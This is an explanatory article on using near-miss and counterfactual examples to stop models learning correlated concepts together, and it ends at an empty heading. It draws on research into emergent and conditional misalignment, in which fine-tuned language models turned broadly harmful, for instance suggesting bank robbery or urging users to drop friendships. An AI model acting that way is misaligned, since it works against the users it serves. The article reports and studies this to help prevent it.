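# Teaching models to separate correlated concepts with contrastive near-miss examples

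## Near-miss examples and the problem of correlated concepts

A near miss is an example that does not belong to a concept because of one or a few differences from a true member. Machine-learning researchers have worked with near misses since 1970, when Patrick Winston built a program that learned what an arch is partly from things that were almost arches. Near misses are now relevant to a weakness of large language models. When two properties occur together in a model's training examples, the model often learns both, even if the developer wanted only one.

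An assistant looks malicious if it puts insecure code in its answer to an ordinary programming request without any warning, but it is being helpful if it writes exactly the same code for a teacher who wants flawed examples for a class on secure programming. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on both kinds of conversation, and only the unexplained insecure code made the models broadly harmful in the researchers' tests, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

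This kind of training is called fine-tuning. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues that training on a much smaller set of examples, usually requests paired with answers, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make similar answers more probable. The procedure doesn't indicate which property of an answer the developer cares about.

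### Four cells, two of them empty

Insecure code and malicious intent are correlated concepts, which means they occur together in the training data but either can occur without the other. Crossing them gives a table with four cells, in which the rows represent the purpose implied by the context and the columns represent the behaviour.

| Purpose implied by the context | Insecure code | Secure code |
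|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A hole slipped into the answer to an ordinary request | Well-built spyware for someone who means to use it |
| Legitimate | Flawed code that a teacher asked for | Sound code for an ordinary request |

Suppose a training set fills only the top-left and bottom-right cells, so that insecure code always comes with a harmful purpose and secure code with a legitimate one. Such examples are equally consistent with "write insecure code" and "work against the user". The insecure-code set covers even less, because all its examples are in the top-left cell. The model's earlier training as a helpful assistant presumably supplies the bottom-right cell.

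Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, worked out the logic for image classifiers. Let every training image show one of several shapes in one of as many colours, with shape 1 always in colour 1 and labelled 1, shape 2 always in colour 2 and labelled 2, and so on. Write Θ_diag for all the settings of the network's weights that fit this training set without error, Θ_colour for the settings that label every possible image by its colour, and Θ_shape for those that label every possible image by its shape. Then

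Θ_colour ⊂ Θ_diag, Θ_shape ⊂ Θ_diag, and Θ_colour ∩ Θ_shape = ∅.

Labelling by colour and labelling by shape both give a perfect training score, but no network can follow both rules, because shape 2 in colour 1 would need two labels. Only such off-diagonal images, where colour and shape point to different labels, show which rule a network has learned. The choice is far from random. When colour, shape, scale and orientation all predicted the label equally well, three very different network designs all relied on colour. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a general tendency for networks to learn the simpler cue first.

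Something similar may happen when a model is trained on insecure code. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment takes a smaller change to a model's weights than misalignment confined to one task, and is more stable. If so, the model learns general misalignment more easily than the narrow behavior, and a developer who wants only the narrow behavior has to supply examples that rule out the general one.

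A cue that predicts the right answer in training but not in general is a spurious feature. For example, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) mention in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital. The standard experimental example is Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds and the background is the spurious feature. According to *SAGE* (2026), its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Bird and background are mismatched in only 5% of these images, so a network that uses only the background is right 95% of the time.

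A useful near miss supplies a combination of features that the other examples lack. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) illustrates this with family trees. Ian is Kate's grandfather because he is male and a parent of one of her parents. Jodie is a parent of the same parent but is female, so she is a near miss for "grandfather". Ian and Jodie form a minimal pair, which is two examples that differ in only one feature, where that difference changes the correct label or response. A far miss, such as someone unrelated to Kate, would also be a correct negative example, but it would not show which of the many differences mattered.

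Adding good examples is therefore not the same as adding near misses. Dubiński and colleagues built a set of recipes in which every dish with fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient and no other dish did. The safe recipes differed from the poisoned ones in both topic and harm, the two correlated properties, and the set lacked the near miss that would separate them, a safe recipe for fish. After training on a set with 20% poisoned recipes, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a list of ordinary questions. But when the prompt was a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the trip was a road trip. Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern conditional misalignment because it appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

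The two cases also show that a designer can identify the empty cell only after choosing which properties to separate. The designer needs insecure code with an innocent purpose to separate insecurity from malice, and harmless answers on a topic to separate that topic from harm.

### Spillover, and how researchers count it

Spillover is a change in behaviour outside the cases that training was meant to affect. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured it across 24 traits, among them cooperation, power-seeking and spitefulness. They pushed a model towards trait A, by prompting or by training, and scored its answers for every other trait B:

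S(A → B) = (score for B after the push towards A) − (score for B before).

The scores are log-odds, scaled by their standard deviation. Across 237 successful runs, the other traits shifted on average about a quarter as much as the intended one. Some of these shifts were unwelcome. For example, fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 on this scale. Spillover was also hard to predict. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a strong language model, correlated with the results of fine-tuning at about 0.35 at best, while results from the same training on other models correlated with them at 0.71.

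Hunter and colleagues studied existing correlations between traits. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created correlations on purpose, which shows more clearly that co-occurrence in training data can cause them. They trained models on documents about an invented character, Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. The documents alone changed neither behaviour. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models only on the duck-like explanations, the models began urging users to let their friendships lapse. Across three such characters and two models, the untrained behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of sampled responses. It never appeared in models that had not been trained on the documents, and it appeared in at most 10% of responses when one of the models was fine-tuned on a different but comparable behaviour. A near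 miss for Ducky would be a character who explains science in the same way but encourages human friendships.

Emergent misalignment, the most studied form of spillover, is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained to give wrong advice on car maintenance suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

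Researchers disagree about the cause. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: training selects a persona the model had already learned, the effect is ordinary learning from the data, or it follows from the geometry of the model's internals.

Most studies count misaligned answers by asking the fine-tuned model open-ended questions and having a second language model, the judge, score each answer from 0 to 100 on both alignment and coherence. Under the rule in *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026), an answer is misaligned if it scores above 50 on coherence and below 30 on alignment. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that are misaligned. For example, if 250 of 1,000 coherent answers score below 30 on alignment, the rate is 25%.

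The coherence floor keeps gibberish out of the count of misaligned answers. A judge may well give word salad a low alignment score, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out, so without a floor the misalignment rate would rise whenever answers became less fluent. An answer can be coherent without being correct or kind. Under the judge's instructions reproduced in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a completely incorrect answer, or something a mean person might say, can still score 100 for coherence.

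The resulting percentage is a rough measure. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it changes with the questions, the judge and the cut-offs, and that it can count lost ability as bad intent. The choice of judge does not always matter much, since two of Epifano's judges produced alignment scores that correlated at 0.95. A more serious problem is that a single percentage does not show what kind of misalignment a model has. When Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, models with nearly the same overall rate misbehaved in quite different ways. Comparisons within a study, with the same questions and judge throughout, are therefore safer than comparisons between studies.

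### Behaviour and representation

Each layer of a language model turns the input text into a long list of numbers, called the input's representation at that layer. One can picture this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how inputs that activate similar features lie near one another in this space. A direction is a line through the space along which a concept's presence varies. The further along the line a point lies, the more of the concept the input contains. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a productive but unconfirmed hypothesis, known as the linear representation hypothesis.

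To find a direction, researchers commonly subtract one average from another. In a recipe that Kaczér and colleagues use, a model answers N questions twice, once under an instruction to be evil and once under an instruction to be helpful. With h₊(qᵢ) and h₋(qᵢ) for its average representations while it answers question qᵢ in the two conditions, the "evil" direction at that layer is

e = (1/N) Σ h₊(qᵢ) − (1/N) Σ h₋(qᵢ).

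Such a direction can change a model's behavior. When OpenAI researchers added a "misaligned persona" direction to the representations of an ordinary model, the model gave misaligned responses. But the subtraction captures whatever differs between the two sets of answers, so if evil answers are also shorter or ruder, the direction will partly reflect length or rudeness too. The tool used to measure the problem of correlated concepts can therefore mix those concepts itself.

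Training on near misses is meant to reduce spillover in the model's behaviour by making its representations of the two concepts more distinct, for instance by moving their directions further apart, but either effect could occur without the other.

Examples that break a correlation can improve a model's behaviour without changing its representation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of the Waterbirds dataset in which the background always predicted the type of bird. The network scored 38.4% on the group of test images it handled worst, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. It had encoded the birds well but used the background to classify them. Retraining only the final layer, on a small set in which birds and backgrounds varied independently, greatly improved accuracy on the worst group and left the representation unchanged.

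Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a related gap between language models' behaviour and their internal representations. They trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models' use of the dropped rules soon fell from about half of all cases to almost none, but they still represented a phrase built with a dropped rule almost exactly like its permitted synonym. The two representations moved apart only after orders of magnitude more training. A model could therefore pass a behavioural test early in fine-tuning without showing any new internal distinction.

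Models can also separate concepts internally without behaving accordingly. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found that models internally separate harmful from harmless requests in languages such as Swahili and Khmer even when they fail to refuse the harmful ones. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), fine-tuning substantially reorganised the representations of three models, while their refusal rates on harmful prompts stayed at around 2% to 3%. Testing the whole hypothesis therefore requires measuring both the misalignment rate and the separation of concepts in the same models, because a fall in the misalignment rate is no evidence of cleaner concepts, and cleaner concepts do not guarantee better behaviour.

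### Three ways to build a contrast

Fine-tuning studies have built their contrasts in three ways, and each varies something different.

The teacher's request for vulnerable code, in the bottom-left cell of the table, keeps the answer the same and changes the stated purpose. Only the user's message differs, so anything the model learns from the contrast must depend on that message, though it may depend on the wording as much as on the purpose. Inoculation prompting is a similar technique. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes it as adding an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leaving the request out when the model is in use. Every training prompt includes the request, so the training set has no example without it to serve as the contrast.

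Another design keeps the context but gives good answers. Epifano took a dataset containing bad medical advice and replaced 1,712 of the bad examples with the same number of correct answers to new medical questions. This kept the subject and changed the quality of the advice, but it also changed the questions. Many studies match their examples less closely. Data mixing means adding aligned examples of any kind to a fine-tuning set, and Kaczér and colleagues drew theirs from general instructions on many subjects. These examples differ from the harmful ones in both topic and quality, so they are far misses, like the fishless recipes.

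The closest match keeps the question and corrects the answer. Epifano instructed another language model to rewrite the bad medical answers so that each was accurate, kept its format and tone, and stayed within 25% of its original length. The two versions then differ almost only in the quality of the advice. However, each correction replaces the bad answer in the training set, so in a single training run the model sees corrected answers to some questions and bad answers to others, but never both for the same question.

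## What theory says a near miss teaches

Patrick Winston described the arch program in a 1970 thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, and a 1975 book chapter. The program learned from scenes of children's building blocks. It needed only a handful because each one changed its description of an arch in a definite way. Language models learn quite differently, through small changes to a very large number of weights, but near misses serve much the same purpose in both cases and fail for much the same reasons.

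### The arch lesson

*Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) describes a lesson that uses four scenes to teach a program. In the first, two upright blocks support a third. The program turns the scene into a network of objects and relations, such as one block supporting another. A teacher labels the scene an arch, and the program stores the network under that name.

In the second scene, the uprights touch. The program compares the new network with those in its memory, finds the arch to be the closest match, and tentatively identifies the scene as an arch. It also describes the difference, which is the contact between the uprights. The teacher then says that this is not an arch, so the program changes its description of an arch to exclude the scene by attaching a "rejection pointer" to the contact relation. From then on, nothing with touching uprights counts as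 an arch.

The third scene, another near miss, lacks the support relations, so the program attaches an "enforcement pointer" to them, which makes support a requirement. The fourth scene is a genuine arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick. To include it, the program loosens its description by searching its memory for the smallest class that contains both bricks and wedges, which is "prism". The resulting description is a prism-shaped body resting on two upright blocks that do not touch each other.

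In *Lecture 15* of an MIT course in 2010, Winston stated as a general rule that near misses always narrow the description and positive examples always broaden it. Each example teaches something in one step, whereas a neural network learns very little from each of thousands of examples.

The one-step lesson depends on how the program describes a scene. When Winston takes the top block off its supports, two support relations disappear, one for each upright, but he counts them as one difference because they are the same kind of relation. The network also leaves out surface blemishes and the heights of the blocks, so scenes that differ only in those ways have the same description. Whether a negative example is a near miss therefore depends partly on the learner.

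Minsky and Papert point out that, as a result, the finished description doesn't quite match an adult's idea of an arch, because it doesn't mention the passage through the middle. Pushing the uprights together closes the passage and also brings the blocks into contact. The program had a built-in relation for contact, so it learned that the uprights must not touch. Two uprights that almost touch would satisfy its description, though nothing could pass between them. Even in this simple world, the contrast taught a feature that differed across the pair but was only a stand-in for the passage that makes an arch useful.

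### When a negative example differs in several ways

Suppose the teacher's first negative example has touching uprights, no support for the top block and a different colour. At least one of these differences disqualifies it, but the label doesn't show which. If a negative example lacks k features that the known arch has, any non-empty subset of those features could be the required ones, which gives 2ᵏ − 1 possibilities: one when k = 1, seven when k = 3, and 1,023 when k = 10.

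Winston's program ranked differences, and for blocks it put support and contact ahead of colour and shape. Minsky and Papert warn that another subject might need another ranking. The program also kept only one description at a time, so a wrong guess or a bad order of examples could lead it irreparably astray, and it might then have to back up or start again from an earlier stage.

Mitchell's (1977) method in *Version Spaces* avoids guessing by keeping every rule that fits all the examples so far. The full set is usually too large to list, so the program stores only its two boundaries. VanLehn (1989), in *Efficient Specialization of Relational Concepts*, defines these as S, the most specific rules that fit, and G, the most general ones. Every other rule that fits lies between some member of S and some member of G.

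A textbook example in *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* concerns which articles a user reads. After two examples, the most specific rule is that the user reads articles that are about crime, non-academic and non-local. The user then skips an academic article on another subject. This far miss leaves two most general rules, that the user reads anything about crime or reads anything non-academic. In the fifth example, the user reads an academic article about crime, which rules out the second of these. The two rules that remain disagree only about local crime stories, so the program can identify a local crime story as the example it needs next, which corresponds to an empty cell in the insecure-code table.

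The number of most general rules that fit the data can grow quickly as ambiguous examples accumulate. Suppose 20 negative examples each lack two features of the known positive example, and no feature is missing twice. Each example could be negative because the rule requires either of its two missing features, so 2²⁰, or just over a million, most general rules fit the data. If each example had lacked only one feature, there would be a single most general rule. According to *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces*, Haussler proved in 1988 that G, the set of most general rules that fit the data, can grow exponentially with the amount of data, even when rules are simple lists of required features.

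VanLehn's program Sierra, which learned procedures from examples, often took 30 hours or more to process a few negative examples. Each time one of them matched a rule, Sierra searched for every minimal way to tighten the rule, with 30 to 150 conditions to choose from at each step. This task is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. VanLehn's improved search took a minute or two, but its worst-case running time still grew exponentially.

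Smith and Rosenbloom (1990), in *Incremental Non-Backtracking Focusing*, studied concepts whose features form trees, as "brick", "prism" and "object" do. They proved that if a set of examples is enough to single out one such concept, the positive examples and near misses in that set are enough on their own. Their learning method also runs in polynomial time, so its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of examples.

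The order of examples turned out to matter less than Winston's program suggested. In 1977 Young, Plotkin and Linz, in *Analysis of an Extended Concept-Learning Task*, replaced his single description with a pair of bounds for each feature. The lower bound covers what the examples have shown to be acceptable, and the upper bound limits how general the concept can be. Positive examples move only the lower bound, and negative examples move only the upper one. Young and colleagues showed that the outcome is then the same regardless of the order of the examples. If all the positive examples come first, the learner never has to backtrack, because they have by then removed the accidental features, such as colour, that would otherwise compete to explain a near miss.

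Bundy (1981), in *The Winston-Plotkin-Young-Linz Learning Program*, documents a working version that uses a small tree of the ways two blocks can meet. They are either separate or touching, and touching blocks either "marry" or "abut". Suppose the upright marries the top in every arch so far, but abuts it in a new specimen. If the teacher accepts the specimen, the lower bound rises from "marries" to "touch". If the teacher calls it a near miss, the upper bound falls to "marries", the two bounds meet, and the program has learned that relation. The program depends on a consistent teacher. Given contradictory evidence, it tries to remake an earlier choice and then, in Bundy's words, will "collapse in a heap".

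A program first has to decide which block in one scene corresponds to which in the other. Bundy's version tries every pairing and scores each relation 0 if the specimen clearly fits, 2 if it clearly doesn't, and 1 if that is still undecided. It then picks the pairing with the lowest total. This assumes that even the negative examples are almost arches. That assumption fails for a far miss, so the program may compare the wrong parts.

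All these learners rely on somebody to supply the near misses. *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses* (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2010) describes a program that found its own. For each new sketch, it searched its memory for a similar sketch with the opposite label and lined up the parts of the two. If they were similar enough, it treated every difference between them as potentially important. In one case, it compared an arch that had a wedge on top with a non-arch that had a brick on top and touching uprights. It wrongly concluded that arches need wedges, and dropped that condition later when it processed a second arch, which had a brick on top.

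McLure and colleagues tested the program on 44 sketches, training on three quarters of them at a time. It classified 79% correctly by similarity alone and 86% with near-miss analysis, a gain of three sketches. Wrongly accepted sketches fell from eight to two, but wrongly rejected ones rose from one to four because some learned conditions were too strict. Near misses narrow a concept, and they can narrow it too far if there aren't enough varied positive examples.

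### Near misses in a linear model

A statistical learner chooses the weights that best fit all its training data on average, so one near miss is weighed against every other example and doesn't by itself mark a relation as required or forbidden. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analyse this effect in a model simple enough to solve by hand. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of training examples with one feature edited, and changes the label only if the edit calls for it. Joshi and He study only small edits that flip the label.

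Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let each example have two features:

x_r = y + noise, and x_s = y + noise.

The two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The feature x_r is robust, meaning its relation to the label is the same in training and in later use. The feature x_s is spurious, meaning its relation to the label may change. Nothing in the training data shows which feature is robust and which is spurious. (Joshi and He let each feature be a vector of features, with means yμ_r and yμ_s.)

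The model predicts the label as w_r x_r + w_s x_s, and least squares chooses the weights that minimise the average of (y − w_r x_r − w_s x_s)². Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives two equations, in which E stands for the average over the training data:

E[x_r²] w_r + E[x_r x_s] w_s = E[x_r y]

E[x_r x_s] w_r + E[x_s²] w_s = E[x_s y]

Each squared feature averages 2, with 1 from the label and 1 from the noise. The other three averages are 1, because both features follow the label. The equations become 2w_r + w_s = 1 and w_r + 2w_s = 1, so both weights are 1/3 and the model relies on the two features equally.

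We now add ideal counterfactuals, which are edited copies of the examples. The edit flips the label and moves x_r by −2y, to its typical value for the opposite label, but leaves x_s unchanged. A copy of a positive example then has label −1 and x_r near −1, but its x_s is still near +1. These copies belong in the off-diagonal cells, where the robust and spurious features disagree.

If a fraction p of the training set consists of such copies, x_s agrees with the label in the originals and disagrees in the copies. The average of x_s y is therefore (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. Call this number c. The average of x_r x_s is also c, and the other averages don't change. The equations are now

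2w_r + c w_s = 1 and c w_r + 2w_s = c,

and their solution is

w_r = (2 − c²)/(4 − c²), w_s = c/(4 − c²).

The table gives the weights for several values of p. The last two columns, derived from the same model, give the share of new examples for which the prediction has the correct sign, first when x_s still follows the label and then when it points the opposite way.

| Share of counterfactuals, p | Robust weight | Spurious weight | Accuracy, x_s as in the original data | Accuracy, x_s reversed |
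|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 91% | 64% |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 89% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 84% | 84% |

The last row is Joshi and He's case, with one edited copy for every original. The model ignores the spurious feature in this case, even though no edit changed it. A small share of counterfactuals helps only a little. With 5% of examples mismatched, as in the Waterbirds pictures, the weights would be 0.37 and 0.28. If the share exceeds half, the spurious weight turns negative, reaching −0.24 at p = 0.9, because x_s now predicts the opposite label.

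However, while the old correlation holds, a model that ignores the spurious feature loses eight percentage points of accuracy, because that feature is a second noisy signal of the label. A developer who tests only on data like the original training set would conclude that the counterfactuals had made the model worse.

Winston's program needed a single near miss, and the linear model needs half the data. The difference is due to noise. If the noise has variance v instead of 1, the spurious weight becomes

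w_s = cv/((1 + v)² − c²).

With v = 0 this is zero for any p strictly between 0 and 1, so even a tiny share of near misses is enough to remove all weight from the spurious feature, as with the blocks. When the features are noisy, the average of two readings is usually more accurate than one reading, even if one of them is sometimes misleading. The best fit to the data therefore keeps some weight on the spurious feature.

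In this model, least squares depends only on averages over the whole set, not on comparisons between a near miss and its partner. With unlimited data, fresh examples from the off-diagonal cells would therefore work exactly as well as edited copies of old ones. Pairing helps in a small sample because the two members of a pair have the same x_s and opposite labels, so their contributions to the average of x_s y cancel exactly. The contributions of unrelated examples cancel only roughly.

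A far miss, by contrast, flips both features along with the label, which produces an ordinary example of the other class. The weights stay at 1/3 each no matter how many far misses a developer adds.

### Edits that miss a robust feature

The good result in the last row depends on the edit changing every feature that should affect the label. Joshi and He illustrate the problem with a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. A picture caption says that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It follows that the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in that second sentence makes it contradict the caption, and so would changing "two" to "three". But if the training pairs change only the verb, the number is the same in both members of every pair and has no connection with the label. A simple word-counting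 classifier trained on such a pair would give zero weight to every word except the verbs.

Suppose the model has two robust features, x₁ and x₂, and one spurious feature, x_s, each equal to the label plus noise of variance 1. The edits flip only x₁, so in an edited copy x₂ and x_s still point to the old label. These two features therefore have the same averages in the least-squares equations, and get the same weight, for every value of p. At p = 0.1 the weights on x₁, x₂ and x_s are 0.36, 0.17 and 0.17. At p = 0.5 they are 0.5, 0 and 0, so the fitted model uses neither the spurious feature nor the robust feature x₂.

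| Training data | Weights on x₁, x₂, x_s | Accuracy, x_s as in the original data | Accuracy, x_s pure noise | Accuracy, x_s reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 96% | 88% | 72% |
| Half edited, x₁ and x₂ flipped | 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Half edited, only x₁ flipped | 0.50, 0, 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Training on incompletely edited data produces a worse model than training on the original data if the spurious feature later turns into noise, but a better one if its correlation with the label reverses. Whether partial edits are worth making therefore depends on which change the developer is worried about.

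Joshi and He's Proposition 1 states when partial edits do harm. It assumes unlimited data, unit variances, features that are independent of one another once the label is fixed, and an equal number of originals and edited copies. The robust features together have as much signal as the spurious ones (‖μ_r‖ = ‖μ_s‖ = 1). Write a = ‖μ_r1‖² for the share of the robust signal that lies in the edited features. In the test data, the robust features behave as before and the spurious ones are pure noise. The error of a model is the average squared gap between its predictions and those of the ideal model, which uses all the robust features and no spurious ones. Under these assumptions, according to the proposition, the model trained with partial edits has a larger error than the model trained with none whenever

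a < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767.

In words, the edits would have to cover more than three quarters of the robust signal before they were better than doing nothing.

That threshold is too high, because the proof omits a term. Joshi and He give the error with partial edits as 1/2 + a/(1 + a) − a, which treats the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated in the test data. But both follow the label there, so they are correlated. With the correlation included, the last term becomes 2a/(1 + a) and the error simplifies to

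(1 − a)/(2(1 + a)).

The error without edits is 1/6, as Joshi and He found, so partial edits do harm when a is below 1/2. Half of the robust signal is enough to avoid harm, rather than three quarters, but the qualitative conclusion still holds. If the spurious features reversed at test time instead of turning into noise, the error without edits would rise to 7/18, and partial edits would do harm only when a was below 1/8.

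People who write edits tend to reuse simple patterns, so incomplete coverage is likely in practice, and Joshi and He's experiments with crowd-written text edits support this. In an extreme case, if every example were flipped by inserting a word such as "not", the model would rely on negation alone.

The same reasoning applies to a developer who wants a language model to separate insecure code from malice. If every innocent request for insecure code in the training pairs says the code is for a course, the pairs vary only one sign of a legitimate purpose. Nothing in them would teach the model that a security tester's request is also innocent.

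### What the linear model leaves out

Least squares describes where training ends if it runs to completion, but fine-tuning runs are often short, so the order in which a model learns things matters. In the two-feature model without noise, even a few near misses eventually drive the spurious weight to zero. In this example, both weights start at zero, and gradient descent, the usual method, adjusts them by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

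In an ordinary example, x_r and x_s are equal, so the example pushes both weights the same way and affects only their sum. In a near miss, x_r and x_s are opposite, so the near miss affects only the difference between the weights. The sum approaches its final value at a rate proportional to 1 − p, and the difference at a rate proportional to p. With 5% near misses, the model takes 19 times as long to separate the two features as to learn their combined weight. When its predictions for ordinary examples come within 1% of the correct value, the weights are still about 0.60 on the robust feature and 0.39 on the spurious one. A developer who watched only the accuracy on ordinary examples would stop training far too early.

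Features also differ in how prominent they are in the input. If x_s has three times the scale of x_r, the final least-squares predictions don't change, because a smaller weight compensates, but the path to them does. With 5% near misses, the spurious feature contributes about eight times as much to the prediction as the robust one after the first small step of gradient descent, because its larger scale increases both its weight and the value that the weight multiplies. An even split between matched and mismatched examples removes this early advantage, because the spurious feature then has no average relation to the label at any point in training.

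These are mild, linear versions of simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on features that are simple to compute. A linear model is given its features, but a real network has to compute most of them from pixels or words, and some take much more computation than others. Colour is available almost directly from the pixels, while shape depends on the arrangement of many pixels, which may partly explain why networks relied on colour rather than shape when both predicted the label equally well. Neural networks can also store several features in overlapping sets of numbers, so changing one feature may disturb another, which cannot happen when each feature has its own input.

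The starting point does not affect the least-squares solution if the data determine a single best fit. But fine-tuning starts with a model that already has strong tendencies, and data that contain only ordinary examples leave them in place. In the noise-free case, any two weights that add up to 1 fit such data perfectly, and gradient descent ends at the pair nearest to where it started. If the weights start at 0 for the robust feature and 0.8 for the spurious one, they end at 0.1 and 0.9, so the model relies on the spurious feature more than it did before fine-tuning.

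A linear model also gives each feature the same effect in every context. Minsky and Papert described a related limitation of the perceptron, an early learning machine that adds up weighted features: it could learn to recognise squares or to recognise circles, but probably not the class "circles or squares". Insecure code raises a similar problem, because whether it is a sign of malice depends on another feature, the purpose of the request. A network with several layers can represent that dependence.

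A network can also represent many easier rules that fit the same examples. If the innocent requests all contain the word "class", the word separates the pairs as well as the request's purpose does, and detecting it takes far less computation. A network with a simplicity bias will tend to learn the word. To teach the purpose, a developer needs more near misses in which the word doesn't predict the purpose, such as a request that mentions a class but asks for code to attack its students.

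## Experiments on people learning similar categories

The order of the training examples makes no difference to a least-squares fit, but it makes a large difference to people. Psychologists have compared two ways of ordering the same examples. In interleaved study the categories alternate, so each example usually follows one from a different category. In blocked study the learner sees all the examples of one category before moving on to the next. (Machine-learning papers also use "interleaving" for data mixing, which changes what the training set contains as well as its order.)

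### Painters' styles

In *Learning Concepts and Categories*, Kornell and Bjork (2008) showed 120 students 72 landscapes and skyscapes by 12 artists, each for three seconds with the artist's surname underneath. Paintings by six of the artists came in blocks, one artist at a time, and paintings by the other six were interleaved. The students then saw new paintings by the same artists and chose the artist's name from a list. Kornell and Bjork expected blocked study to work better, because seeing one artist's paintings in a row should make it easier to notice what they have in common.

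In the first round of the test, students identified 61% of the paintings by artists they had studied in interleaved order and 35% of those by artists they had studied in blocks. Guessing would have given about 8%. When Kornell and Bjork repeated the experiment with each student using only one order, the scores were 59% for interleaved study and 36% for blocked study.

Most students didn't notice the benefit of interleaving. In the first experiment, 78% of them did better with interleaving, yet 78% said afterwards that blocking had helped them at least as much. Kornell and Bjork suggest that a run of paintings by the same artist feels easy to take in, and that students mistake this ease for learning.

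To test whether interleaving only helped students remember names, Kornell and Bjork asked another 80 students whether each new painting was by any of the artists they had studied. The paintings that students should have rejected were close to near misses, since each was by an unfamiliar artist whose style resembled that of a studied one. Students correctly accepted 77% of new paintings by the interleaved artists and 67% of those by the blocked artists, so the benefit didn't depend on remembering names. However, they wrongly accepted paintings by unfamiliar artists about equally often in both conditions. Perhaps comparing the 12 artists taught students which features distinguish those artists from one another, and these features don't necessarily distinguish them from other artists.

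### Contrast or spacing

Interleaving puts different artists side by side, but it also spreads each artist's paintings over a longer period, and spacing out repetitions is known to improve memory. Kang and Pashler (2012), in *Learning Painting Styles*, separated the two effects using paintings by three artists. In one condition, they kept each artist's paintings in a block but inserted 11.5 seconds of unrelated material after each painting. According to Zulkiply and Burt (2012), in *The exemplar interleaving effect in inductive learning*, students scored 60% after ordinary blocked study, 61% after blocked study with gaps, and 68% after interleaved study. The gaps alone made almost no difference, and Kang and Pashler concluded that interleaving helps because it draws attention to the differences between categories, which is called the discriminative-contrast hypothesis.

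If that is right, anything that separates the neighbouring examples should reduce the benefit. *Similarity matters*, a meta-analysis of this research (Brunmair and Richter, 2019), attributes this prediction to Birnbaum and colleagues, who tested it on photographs of birds and butterflies. In one experiment, 114 students learned 16 species of butterfly, half of them in blocks and half interleaved. For half of the students, a trivia question filled a ten-second gap between photographs. The table shows how often the students identified new photographs correctly.

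| Between photographs | Blocked | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 36% |
| A trivia question | 28% | 29% |

The benefit of interleaving disappeared when students could no longer compare one butterfly with the next. The experiment with birds gave stronger evidence, because it kept the average delay between photographs of the same species constant. People who answered a trivia question before every photograph learned less than people who answered eight questions and then saw eight photographs in a row.

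Spacing had some effect of its own, though. A third experiment interleaved all the butterflies and showed each species next to equally many others, but the number of photographs between two of the same species averaged either three or fifteen. Students scored 29% with the shorter spacing and 42% with the longer. *Spacing and Interleaving Effects Require Distinct Theoretical Bases*, a review by Chen, Paas and Sweller (2021), also treats the two as separate effects.

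It isn't clear how close together in time the contrasting examples have to be. Zulkiply and Burt had students study paintings by 12 artists. Students scored 48% after interleaved study, 41% when 30 seconds of trivia separated the interleaved paintings, and 32% after ordinary blocked study. The drop from 48% to 41% was not statistically significant, but with 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Brunmair and Richter pooled 17 results from studies that varied the gap. They found a large benefit of interleaving when examples followed one another immediately and a small, uncertain one when there were gaps of 10 or 30 seconds.

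### When blocking works better

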